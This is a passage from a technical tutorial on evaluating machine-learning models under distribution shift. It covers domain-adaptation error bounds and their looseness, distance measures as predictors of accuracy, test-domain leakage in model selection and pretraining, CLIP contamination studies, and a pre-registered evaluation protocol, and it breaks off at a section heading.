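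The best-known bound avoids Lipschitz constants by comparing models with one another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider binary classification and a set H of candidate models, such as all linear classifiers. Their divergence looks for the two models in H whose rate of disagreement changes most between P and Q:

d(P, Q) = 2 · sup |P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|, over all h and h′ in H

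The *joint error* λ is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single model in H achieves. The bound is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The proof uses the model h* that achieves λ. Under Q, the error of f is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which f and h* disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher under Q than under P. Under P, it is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

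An earlier version of the bound in the same paper uses the L₁ divergence, which compares the probabilities of all regions of input. This inflates the bound, because most regions are irrelevant to the models in H. The L₁ divergence also can't, in general, be estimated accurately from finite samples. The restricted divergence can be estimated with a domain classifier, and the proxy A-distance of the previous section is derived from this estimate.

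The joint error, λ, has the same role here as the unchanged labelling rule has in the Wasserstein bound. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both datasets have the same labelling rule and that rule belongs to H. Otherwise, an evaluator needs labels from Q to calculate it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that bringing the inputs closer together may not help if no model in H does well on both datasets.

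### Why the bounds are often loose

A bound is *vacuous* if it permits an error rate of 100% or more. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) evaluated the most promising published bounds on image classification and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for limited samples, especially where they interact with the measure of shift.

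The sampling term of Ben-David and colleagues shows how large the problem is. With m unlabelled examples from each dataset, a probability of at least 1 − δ that the bound holds, and a class H of complexity v (its VC dimension), the term is

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

A linear classifier with 99 features has v = 100. With 10,000 examples from each dataset and δ = 0.05, the term is about 1.8, so the bound on the error rate is above 100% even if the two distributions are identical. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 23 million examples from each dataset. Neural networks usually have a far larger v.

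The Wasserstein bound has a similar weakness. Two samples of 1,000 points from the same Gaussian with 1,000 features have an estimated distance of more than 40, for the reasons given in the previous section. With L = 0.02, the bound would allow the loss to rise by more than 0.8 even though there is no shift.

L is a worst-case value. The simplest way to bound it for a network is to multiply the constants of its layers. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if no difference between real inputs doubles at every layer. Measuring distance at a later layer leaves fewer constants to multiply. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, point out that the choice of layer is a trade-off, because early layers tend to have more dimensions, which makes distances harder to estimate, while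 the mapping from a later layer to the answer may be more sensitive.

### Zero distance with total failure, large distance with none

Suppose two hospitals have identical collections of radiographs, but the training hospital records pneumonia as 1 and the new hospital records it as 0. A model with 100% accuracy at the training hospital has 0% accuracy at the new one. Yet every distance between the inputs is 0, and a domain classifier can only guess. The Wasserstein bound does not apply, because the labelling rule has changed. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues remains correct, because every prediction is right at one hospital and wrong at the other, so λ = 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. But an evaluator could not discover that λ is 1 without labels from the new hospital.

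A distance can also be large when accuracy stays the same. Suppose an input has two features, and both the correct label and the model's answer depend only on x₁. A new scanner adds 100 to x₂, which had a standard deviation of 1. The Wasserstein distance and the Mahalanobis distance between the means are both 100, and a domain classifier separates the datasets perfectly. Because x₁ is unaffected, the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

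Measuring the distance in the model's representation solves this second problem, since the representation contains only x₁, whose distribution has not shifted. But this measurement can hide a failure. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that a representation can give a small training error and a small divergence while the test error is large. For example, suppose training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is positive for every x between −0.5 and 1.5. A representation that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones maps both datasets onto the range from 0 to 1. A model that answers "positive" above 0.5 is then right on every training input and wrong on every test input, although the distance between the two datasets in the representation is 0.

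Training methods that push the representations of two datasets together carry this risk. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which two solutions both score perfectly on such a method's objective but have very different test errors. The labelled training data and unlabelled test data are not enough to tell which solution is better.

### Adding a term for concept shift

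A bound that covers changed labels needs a measure of concept shift. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules over P or over Q, whichever average is smaller. But as Federici and colleagues noted, the training hospital's rule is undefined outside the support of its own data. If that hospital never treated anyone over 80 and Q includes such patients, the average over Q is undefined. The average over P is also undefined if the training data include patients who never occur in Q.

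Chen and Xia avoid this by comparing labels between different but similar inputs. They first find the plan γ* with the lowest entropic transport cost between the two sets of inputs, and then measure how much the labels differ between the inputs that it matches:

S_cov = W_β(P, Q), for the inputs

S_cpt = E_γ*[ W₁( P(y|x), Q(y|x′) ) ]

Both labels in a matched pair come from inputs that do occur, so S_cpt is defined even if the supports do not overlap. Their bound is

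R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L_f L₁ S_cov + L₂ S_cpt

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the model, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the loss changes with the model's output and with the label. The reasoning is the same as before, except that the loss can now differ within a matched pair for two reasons, a different input or a different label.

For example, the training inputs could be 0, with label 0, and 10, with label 1, and the test inputs 1 and 11, both with label 0. The model's output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 10 and stays at 1 beyond that, so L_f = 0.1 and the training error is 0. The loss is the absolute difference between output and label, so L₁ and L₂ equal 1. With β = 0, the best plan matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. The inputs in each pair are 1 unit apart, so S_cov = 1. The labels agree in the first pair and differ in the second, so S_cpt = 0.5. The bound is 0 + 0.1 + 0.5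 = 0.60. The model outputs 0.1 and 1 on the test inputs, so its true error is 0.55.

S_cpt is broader than concept shift as defined earlier. For example, if inputs are positive only above 10, and all training inputs are at 0 and all test inputs are at 20, S_cpt is 1 although the rule has not changed. Randomness in the labels can also inflate the estimate, because it compares single labels rather than label probabilities. If 10% of images are positive at random in both hospitals, 18% of matched pairs have different labels even though the relation between image and label is the same in both. Chen and Xia prove an upper limit on this excess.

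The paper lists nine earlier bounds and says that none of them can be estimated from samples. Its own bound can be, but estimating S_cpt requires labels from the test data. An evaluator who has those labels can measure the test error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on three real tasks. One used data from a contest to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure. They trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and used each of 120 others as a test set. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors. The concept-shift term was large, which Chen and Xia identify as the reason thousands of contestants had struggled to generalise to new families.

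The ColoredMNIST experiment compared ordinary training with two methods that reduce differences between the representations of the training domains. The bound tracked the test error through 5,000 training steps, and both methods had lower bounds and lower errors than ordinary training. On PACS, the bound was much further above the error but followed its trend within each run. Some agreement between the bound and the error is expected in all three tasks because the bound already uses the test labels.

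Chen and Xia used simulated data to test the effect of distance alone more cleanly. They trained a logistic regression on data that followed a logistic rule, then moved the test inputs progressively further from the training data while keeping the rule the same. The test error hardly changed, because the model had learned the correct rule.

### Does distance predict accuracy across test sets?

The bounds do not show whether distance is a useful predictor in practice. Most studies test this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger loss, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed.

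Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, measured the Fréchet distance between CIFAR-10 images and 95 corrupted versions of them. *TabMF* (2026) turns each data table into a vector and compares the distances between vectors with published accuracy losses on nine prediction tasks. *OT on the Map* (2026) uses optimal transport to compare images from different places. It measures accuracy loss relative to a model trained at the destination, so that a place where prediction is hard is not mistaken for a distant one. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) uses the energy distance, which is related to MMD, to test neural networks that imitate climate models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trains detectors to recognise ChatGPT text and tests them on text from other language models.

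| Task | Distance | Rank correlation between distance and loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fréchet | 0.97 |
| Tables, nine tasks | Between dataset vectors | 0.93 |
| Images from different places (Geo-YFCC) | Optimal transport | 0.71 |
| Images from different places (GeoDE) | Optimal transport | 0.34 |
| Climate emulators, by region and physical process | Energy distance | 0.26 to 0.59 |
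| Detectors of AI-generated text | W₂ | −0.37 |

The highest correlation comes from artificial corruptions, which leave the labels unchanged and range from mild to extreme. The result for tabular data is based on nine points, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 0.99. The figures for images from different places are the best obtained across several encoders. The text detectors' performance fell less on more distant language models, but this correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

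Even with a correlation of 0.97, the distance can be a poor guide to accuracy on a single test set. Among the corrupted photographs, Xie and colleagues found one set at a Fréchet distance of 223.36 with an accuracy of 61.06% and another at 224.04 with an accuracy of 46.99%. MMD gave a similar result, with accuracies of 66.53% at a distance of 87.63 and 47.73% at 88.35. The distance separates mild corruptions from severe ones, but at a given distance some types of corruption reduce accuracy far more than others.

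Xie and colleagues concluded that class separation matters more than distance from the training data. Their Dispersion Score groups the test images by predicted class and measures how far the centre of each group lies from the centre of all the images. On the corrupted photographs, its average rank correlation with the error was 0.99, a small improvement. The linear fit between the score and the error improved more, with R² rising from 0.87 to 0.97.

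When samples come from different kinds of shift, accuracy can be higher on the more distant ones. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) tests models that look for security flaws in code. Accuracy generally fell as distance from the training data increased. But the samples from a later period were the most distant, and accuracy on them was 57.4%, compared with 51.7% on the samples that tested transfer between projects.

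### Individual cases and nearest neighbours

A distance can also rank single cases, usually by how close each one is to its nearest training examples. In the study of security flaws, distance only weakly predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUC of 0.593. It worked much better for *MIST* (2025), a network that estimates how strongly two variables in a dataset depend on each other. A dataset's average distance to its ten nearest training datasets had a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the squared error.

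Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, controlled the distance more tightly. They listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs and trained transformers to write a program from 1,000 input-output pairs. They measured the *syntactic* distance between programs, which compares the structure of the code, and the *semantic* distance, which compares the shapes of the functions the programs compute.

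When the test programs came from a different distribution than the training programs, those the model solved were closer on average to their nearest training example than those it failed to solve. This gap almost disappeared when Voigt and colleagues trained and tested on programs chosen to be diverse in both structure and behaviour. All the test programs were then close to some training example, so distance explained little about which ones the model solved.

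In another experiment, they trained a model on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of either the syntactic or the semantic space and tested it on the outer 20%. With the syntactic distance, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 18.8% on new programs in the inner region to 13.0% in the outer region, a relative loss of about 30%. With the semantic distance, the share was 13.1% in both regions. Programs can therefore compute something far from the training data without being harder for the model, as long as their structure is familiar. The outer programs in the syntactic space may also be harder in themselves. Training a control model on both regions would show whether they are.

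### Comparing models on one test set

Distance is least dependable for choosing between models. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 copies of a network to classify radar images and recorded the share of test images that each copy placed close to its training data. That share correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of four datasets, where the correlation was about 0.3.

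*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of ranking models by accuracy without test labels, on 29 datasets. One method computes the Wasserstein distance between a model's predicted labels on the test data and the true labels of held-out in-distribution data. A small distance is meant to indicate high accuracy. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models was 0.98 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but −0.92 on CelebA, where the method ranked the best models near the bottom.

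The make-up of the CelebA test set can explain this reversal. The test set contains only blond men, while most people in the training data are not blond. A model that labels every test image correctly therefore predicts 100% blond hair, which is far from the training frequencies, while a model that misses most of the blond men stays close to those frequencies. The Dispersion Score also failed on some natural shifts. Its correlation was 0.90 on the corrupted images but −0.85 on a set of online comments from different demographic groups.

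Most methods did well on NICO++, whose images differ in their backgrounds. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that this is because NICO++ has mainly covariate shift and relatively little concept shift. That would fit the theory, since a distance between inputs can bound the error only if the labelling rule stays the same.

### Using a distance alongside labelled results

A distance is well suited to describing a test set, especially if the evaluator reports it relative to a floor and a ceiling.

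A distance can also rank test sets by severity within one family of shifts, such as increasing levels of blur. The evaluator should first check the ranking on a few labelled sets. If accuracy on those sets falls steadily as distance grows, the distance can help to choose intermediate levels to test. The check does not carry over to another family of shifts, as the security-flaw results show.

The third use of a distance is to find gaps in what the training data covers. It makes sense to spend a limited labelling budget on test cases with no close training examples, like most of the oxygen compounds in the study of crystals. The evaluator should still label some cases close to the training data, because concept shift can affect those just as much.

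No distance computed from inputs can replace these labels, since the same inputs are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Collecting labels is also often easier than obtaining a useful bound. At 90% accuracy, about 400 labelled images give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, with no assumptions about Lipschitz constants or labelling rules. With 400 unlabelled images, the sampling term alone would make the bound for the 99-feature linear classifier vacuous.

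## Comparing models fairly

One model may beat another on an OOD test because it generalises better. The cause may also be more tuning, better pretrained weights, or settings that its developers chose by looking at the test results. A fair comparison rules out these other explanations.

### How test results leak into model selection

Model selection means choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and the checkpoint, which is the saved state of the model to be tested. Developers usually train many candidates and keep the one that scores best on validation data. If those data come from the test domain, the choice uses labels that developers would not have when deploying the model in a new domain, such as a new hospital.

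A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the accuracies of k candidates on the test domain have a standard deviation σ, and that their selection scores have a correlation ρ with those accuracies. If both are roughly normal, the chosen candidate beats the average candidate by

expected gain = ρ · σ · m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal values: 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Suppose 20 pneumonia classifiers average 80% at a new hospital, with σ = 2 points. Validation data from the old hospitals with ρ = 0.5 would pick a classifier with an expected accuracy of 81.9%. Selection on the new hospital's own labels, with ρ close to 1, would give 83.7%. The extra 1.8 points are leakage.

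When developers report accuracy on the same images they used to select a classifier, chance can inflate the result, in addition to the leakage. For example, if 20 equally good classifiers were tested on 1,000 images, the highest score could exceed their true accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

Unequal tuning distorts comparisons even without leakage. Suppose the correlation between candidates' validation and test scores is 0.5 (ρ), and the standard deviation of their test scores is 2 points (σ). A method tuned over 100 candidates will then score about 1.3 points higher on average than an equally good method tuned over 5.

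### DomainBed's three selection rules

In 2020, many papers on OOD generalisation did not report how they chose hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a training method is incomplete without a model-selection rule. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine training methods, and compared three such rules. The last column of the table gives the average OOD accuracy of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, which pools all the training domains and minimises the average error.

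| Selection rule | How it works | What it assumes | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold back part of every training domain and pick the best model on the pooled parts | Test data resemble the training data | 67.0% |
| Held-out training domain | Leave out each training domain in turn, pick the settings with the best average, then retrain on all | Training and test domains come from one common distribution of domains | 63.8% |
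| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | Pick the best model on part of the test domain | Labels from the test domain are available | 68.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid benchmark, and they ask researchers to label such results clearly. When they ran it themselves, they allowed each method at most 20 evaluations on the test domain. They scored the chosen model on a separate part of that domain, so the 1.9-point advantage of test-domain validation does not come from reusing the same images.

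The held-out-domain rule's deficit varies greatly between datasets. Without Colored MNIST, the average deficit falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so each validation model trains on just one.

The selection rule can also change which method scores higher. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% with training-domain validation. With test-domain validation, they scored 70.2% and 58.5%. A paper that used test-domain validation for invariant risk minimisation but training-domain validation for the ordinary training baseline would report a gain of 18.2 points.

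Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested each method with 20 random hyperparameter settings per test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. With training-domain validation, the nine methods' average accuracies ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%, and no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute its performance to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and say that some specialised methods might also improve with these changes.

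Some recent papers still select models on the test domain. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its hyperparameters on the test dataset, and *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) chose models by test-domain validation. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensors, reports results under both training-domain and test-domain selection but warns that the test-domain results are optimistic. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a fourth rule, validating on data from neither the training nor the test distribution. This keeps test data out of model selection but assumes that a model that handles one shift will handle another.

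### When validation picks the wrong model

Validation on training domains is fair, but it helps only if it ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as their performance on shifted data. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* by measuring the rank correlation between validation loss and loss on shifted data across 48 candidate networks. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.77 on molecular property prediction tasks, 0.19 on a drug-response task, and 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks.

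In the task with a correlation of −0.10, every protein variant in the test data was fitter than every variant in the training data. The network that performed best on the test data was four times as wide as the one selected on validation data and was trained with about twice the learning rate. No amount of validation data from the training range could have identified it as the best.

Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried to select networks by properties of the trained network, such as how sharply the loss curves around the solution. These measures did not reliably improve selection. On the other protein task, one of them beat validation in all 20 repetitions, but only because the networks it selected gave nearly the same output for every input. An evaluator should therefore check that a selected model's predictions vary across inputs.

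Choosing models by their accuracy on held-out training domains may not beat ordinary validation, even though it seems closer to the real problem. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a rule that takes the 16 best of 64 configurations by ordinary validation, then scores each by its average accuracy on held-out training domains minus the standard deviation between those domains, and picks the highest. Zaveri designed the rule using complete test results from two image datasets, then froze it before applying it to two others with 14 test domains in total. The average gain over ordinary validation was 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96). The rule did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences from −4.3 to +2.7 points.

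Freezing the rule mattered because test data can also leak through the rule's design. Each configuration in Zaveri's development stage used only training domains, but the rule came from studying test results. A score on those first two datasets would therefore have been weak evidence that the rule works elsewhere. The same applies to a training method's accuracy on PACS if its developers chose which ideas to keep by how well they worked on PACS.

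### Later comparisons with ordinary training

Some later comparisons agree with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no alternative training objective significantly beat ordinary training overall. The strongest method was ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, and its gain of 0.8 points could be due to chance.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in the largest recent study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They built MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, and trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods. For every method, they tried the default settings and 10 random alternatives, chose between them using validation data from the training domains, and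 used three training runs for the chosen settings.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Model trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens) | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (HAC) | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (HUST) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

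The figures for the two action tasks use video and sound. Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but hardly describes the 8.3-point gain on motor faults. They also stress that no method is best on every task. MBCD, for example, was best on kitchen actions and worst on motor faults. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results is a form of test-domain selection, so the figures in the third column are somewhat optimistic. Choosing the method in advance would make the comparison fairer. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that used several training domains.

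*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that ordinary training, which pools data from all the training domains, is suboptimal in a setting where the relation between input and label differs between domains. In that setting, a model that also receives information about the domain can do strictly better.

Copying baseline scores from earlier papers can create an apparent gain that disappears when somebody reruns the experiments. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published and reproduced results on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. IB-ERM, a specialised method, has a published accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training in a shared benchmark. In the paper's own runs, the two scored 50.3% and 49.0%, so the gap fell from 10.3 points to 1.3.

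### Leakage through pretraining

Most image models start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. If the test domain consists of ordinary photographs, the model has in effect seen similar labelled data, even if its developers held that domain out. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this leak by training the same network in two ways. They first updated only the last layer, so that the model relied mainly on its pretrained features, and then separately updated the whole network, so that it learned more from the training domains.

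| Pretraining | Test data | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet with labels | PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet with labels | Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | Office-Home, average | 43.4% | 57.3% |

On photographs, the training domains added almost nothing to the performance of the pretrained weights. They added 31 points on sketches, which are much further from ImageNet by Fréchet distance. Yu and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence of leakage, but it could also arise because updating the whole network damages good pretrained features. Under either explanation, a high score is a poor measure of how well the model generalises from its training domains.

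Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which a network learns from images without category labels. Many standard datasets are too small for training from scratch. When they reran ten methods with self-supervised weights, some rankings changed a great deal. RSC rose from seventh to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth on one network and sixth on another. SWAD, which averages weights along the training path to find a flat region of the loss, came first every time and beat ordinary training by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

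The rankings of methods using self-supervised weights had rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 with the ranking for training from scratch, compared with 0.26 for the ranking using supervised weights. These correlations are very uncertain because there are only ten methods, and several neighbouring methods differ by a few tenths of a point.

Yu and colleagues also propose testing each trained model on several domains, because settings that happen to suit one test domain are less likely to suit three. On one half of the NICO++ dataset, test-domain selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each test domain had its own settings, but by 0.72 points when three test domains shared the same settings. On the other half, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. Developers may also have used earlier test results to narrow the range of settings, and testing on several domains protects against this leak,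 which a formal selection rule does not prevent.

Whether to remove pretraining depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing between two products wants the more accurate one, whatever its starting weights. A researcher who claims that a training method generalises better needs to start every method from the same weights, preferably ones not trained on labelled images like those in the test.

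### CLIP and the similarity of training and test images

Training on web-scale data makes it harder to find a domain that a model has not seen. CLIP models learn to match images with captions from the web, and can then classify a picture by finding the class name that fits best, with no further training. In MMDG-Bench, the largest CLIP model scored 91.1% on HAC, about 20 points above the best trained method, although it had seen none of the benchmark's training domains. On the kitchen videos it scored 33.0%, far below a model trained in the ordinary way. The web contains many cartoons and animals, so the HAC result may reflect familiarity with such images.

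Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP generalises well mainly because its training images resemble the test images. Their test set, ImageNet-Sketch, contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. About 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. They removed every training image that was more similar to a test drawing than any ImageNet photograph was, which was 8.3 million of 201 million images, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%.

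Removing the closest matches to each test image from CLIP's training set left millions of other drawings and paintings in it. For example, a sketch of a dog in the test could lead to the removal of similar dog sketches, while sketches of other animals stayed. The test was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that CLIP generalises well to drawings.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, from CLIP's training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a classifier on these labels to select 57 million natural images. CLIP trained on the selected images scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random web sample of the same size. It scored slightly higher on natural images, 39.7% against 37.0%,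 so its low rendition score was not just the result of worse training data. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the rendition score to 40.8%.

In the 2024 study, *sample contamination* means that the training data contains test images or near-copies of them, and *domain contamination* means that it contains other images in the same style. Deduplication addresses only sample contamination. The classifier used to select natural images had a precision of about 98%, so even 17.8% may slightly overstate how well CLIP handles a style it has never seen.

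### Distortions designed to be new

An evaluator can look for test images that the web is unlikely to contain, instead of filtering the training data. Li and colleagues did this with LAION-C, a benchmark that replaces the blur and noise of ImageNet-C with distortions that were each chosen to be rare online and to test a particular ability. Mosaics and stickers add misleading detail, so the model has to use the whole image. Glitches and bent vertical lines destroy texture, geometric shapes hide parts of the object, and a checkerboard of light and dark cells tests adjustment to local brightness. The benchmark has 16 broad classes, five distortion intensities and more than 130,000 images.

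Using CLIP features, the Fréchet distance from the web collection LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also scored lower on LAION-C, but low accuracy alone is weak evidence of novelty because a familiar distortion can be severe. The table gives the accuracy of one large network, which was pretrained on two billion web images and scored 99.8% on the undistorted versions.

| Distortion | Accuracy of the network | Best person compared with the best of 58 models |
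|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | Model far ahead |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | Similar; person ahead at the highest intensity |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | Model far ahead |
| Glitches | 69.8% | Similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | Model far ahead |

The 19 participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to answer, so they might have done better with more time. People and models tended to fail on different images. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, the models' consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4.

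### Language models with undisclosed training data

Many language model developers do not disclose their training data, so outside evaluators usually can't show that a test is OOD for these models. They can make three weaker claims.

The evaluator can test a model on material that first appeared after its training ended. This rules out exact copies if the stated training cutoff is correct and covers all later rounds of training, and the model has no access to web search. But new material may still closely resemble old material. For example, a mathematics problem published last week may be a familiar exercise with new numbers.

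Accuracy may also drop on newer material because that material is harder. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems published before its training ended and 65% of those published afterwards. An older model, trained before either set appeared, solves 70% and 66%. The older model's 4-point drop suggests that harder problems account for 4 points of the newer model's 15-point drop, leaving 11 that may come from exposure to the earlier set. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' accuracy by the same number of points.

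A second option is to write new tasks and keep them private. The questions can still leak when the evaluator sends them to a developer's servers, so the evaluator should replace them periodically. A private task may also be of the same kind as tasks in the training data. The strongest design uses invented rules or symbols that no earlier text could contain, although such tasks are less like ordinary use.

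The third option is to fine-tune the model on a known dataset and test it on data that differ from that dataset in a known way. The test data are then OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, whatever the model saw before fine-tuning. As in the earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, the evaluator should compare the gains on ID and OOD data, not just the final scores.

A contamination check can find evidence that a model was exposed to test data, but it cannot rule exposure out. An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for shared strings or near-duplicates, but may miss paraphrases and translations. An evaluator without access can give the model the start of a test item and see whether it continues word for word. A long exact continuation is strong evidence of exposure, but its absence proves little. Even a perfect search for copies would miss domain contamination, which made the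 larger difference for CLIP. A report should therefore say "published after training ended" or "outside the fine-tuning data" if that is all the evaluator knows.

### A protocol to fix in advance

The evaluator should write down the following decisions, with a date, before seeing any OOD result:

1. Data and starting weights. Every model uses the same training domains, data augmentation and pretrained weights, or the evaluator reports the difference as part of what is under comparison. The number of domains matters too. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, found that adding training domains under a fixed training budget first raised accuracy and then lowered it.
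2. Selection rule. One rule applies to all models and uses only training domains. Any test-domain results go in a separate table.
3. Tuning budget. Each method gets the same number of trials, such as 20, and the report also states the computing time. Selection by held-out domains with three training domains needs three fits per trial, so equal trials are not equal cost.
4. Seeds. The evaluator repeats the whole search at least three times, as in DomainBed. Repeating only the final training run misses the luck of the search.
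5. Test domains. The plan names them and allows one final test per selected model. If the evaluator designed the selection rule or the method on some of them, others must supply the evidence.
6. Baselines. The evaluator reruns ordinary training and every competing method under these conditions instead of copying scores.
7. Variation. The report gives the difference between methods on each test domain, the average with an interval, and the numbers of wins and losses.

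To compute the confidence interval, the evaluator averages the results across seeds within each test domain, then treats the domains as the independent units. Zaveri points out that five runs on each of 14 domains give 14 independent observations, not 70.

The number of domains also limits what a significance test can show. A sign-flip test takes the difference between two methods on each domain, reverses the signs in every possible combination, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With D domains, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^D. For the four domains of PACS that is 0.125, so even a method that wins on all four by a wide margin cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, which requires at least six test domains.

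## Reading OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy

A model can score well on an OOD test because it is good at the task in general, or because it loses less accuracy than other models when the data shift. OOD accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but evaluators can do so by plotting the OOD accuracy of many models against their in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

### The plot and the probit scale

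Each point in the plot is one model, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model with equal ID and OOD accuracy lies on the diagonal. The models share their training data but differ in architecture, size, settings and training time, so that their accuracies cover a wide range.

The axes usually have a probit scale instead of percentages. The probit of an accuracy a is the value z such that a fraction a of a standard normal distribution lies below z, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. *Accuracy on the line* is the pattern in which the points lie close to a rising straight line, and it is usually clearer on this scale.

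Suppose the fitted line for some pair of datasets is

probit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(ID accuracy) − 0.5

Three models that lie exactly on this line lose very different numbers of percentage points:

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 84.1% | 65.5% | 18.6 |
| 97.7% | 90.3% | 7.4 |

The third model has a small drop in accuracy only because its in-distribution accuracy is so high. A smaller drop for a stronger model therefore does not show that the model handles the shift unusually well.

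### Accuracy on the line

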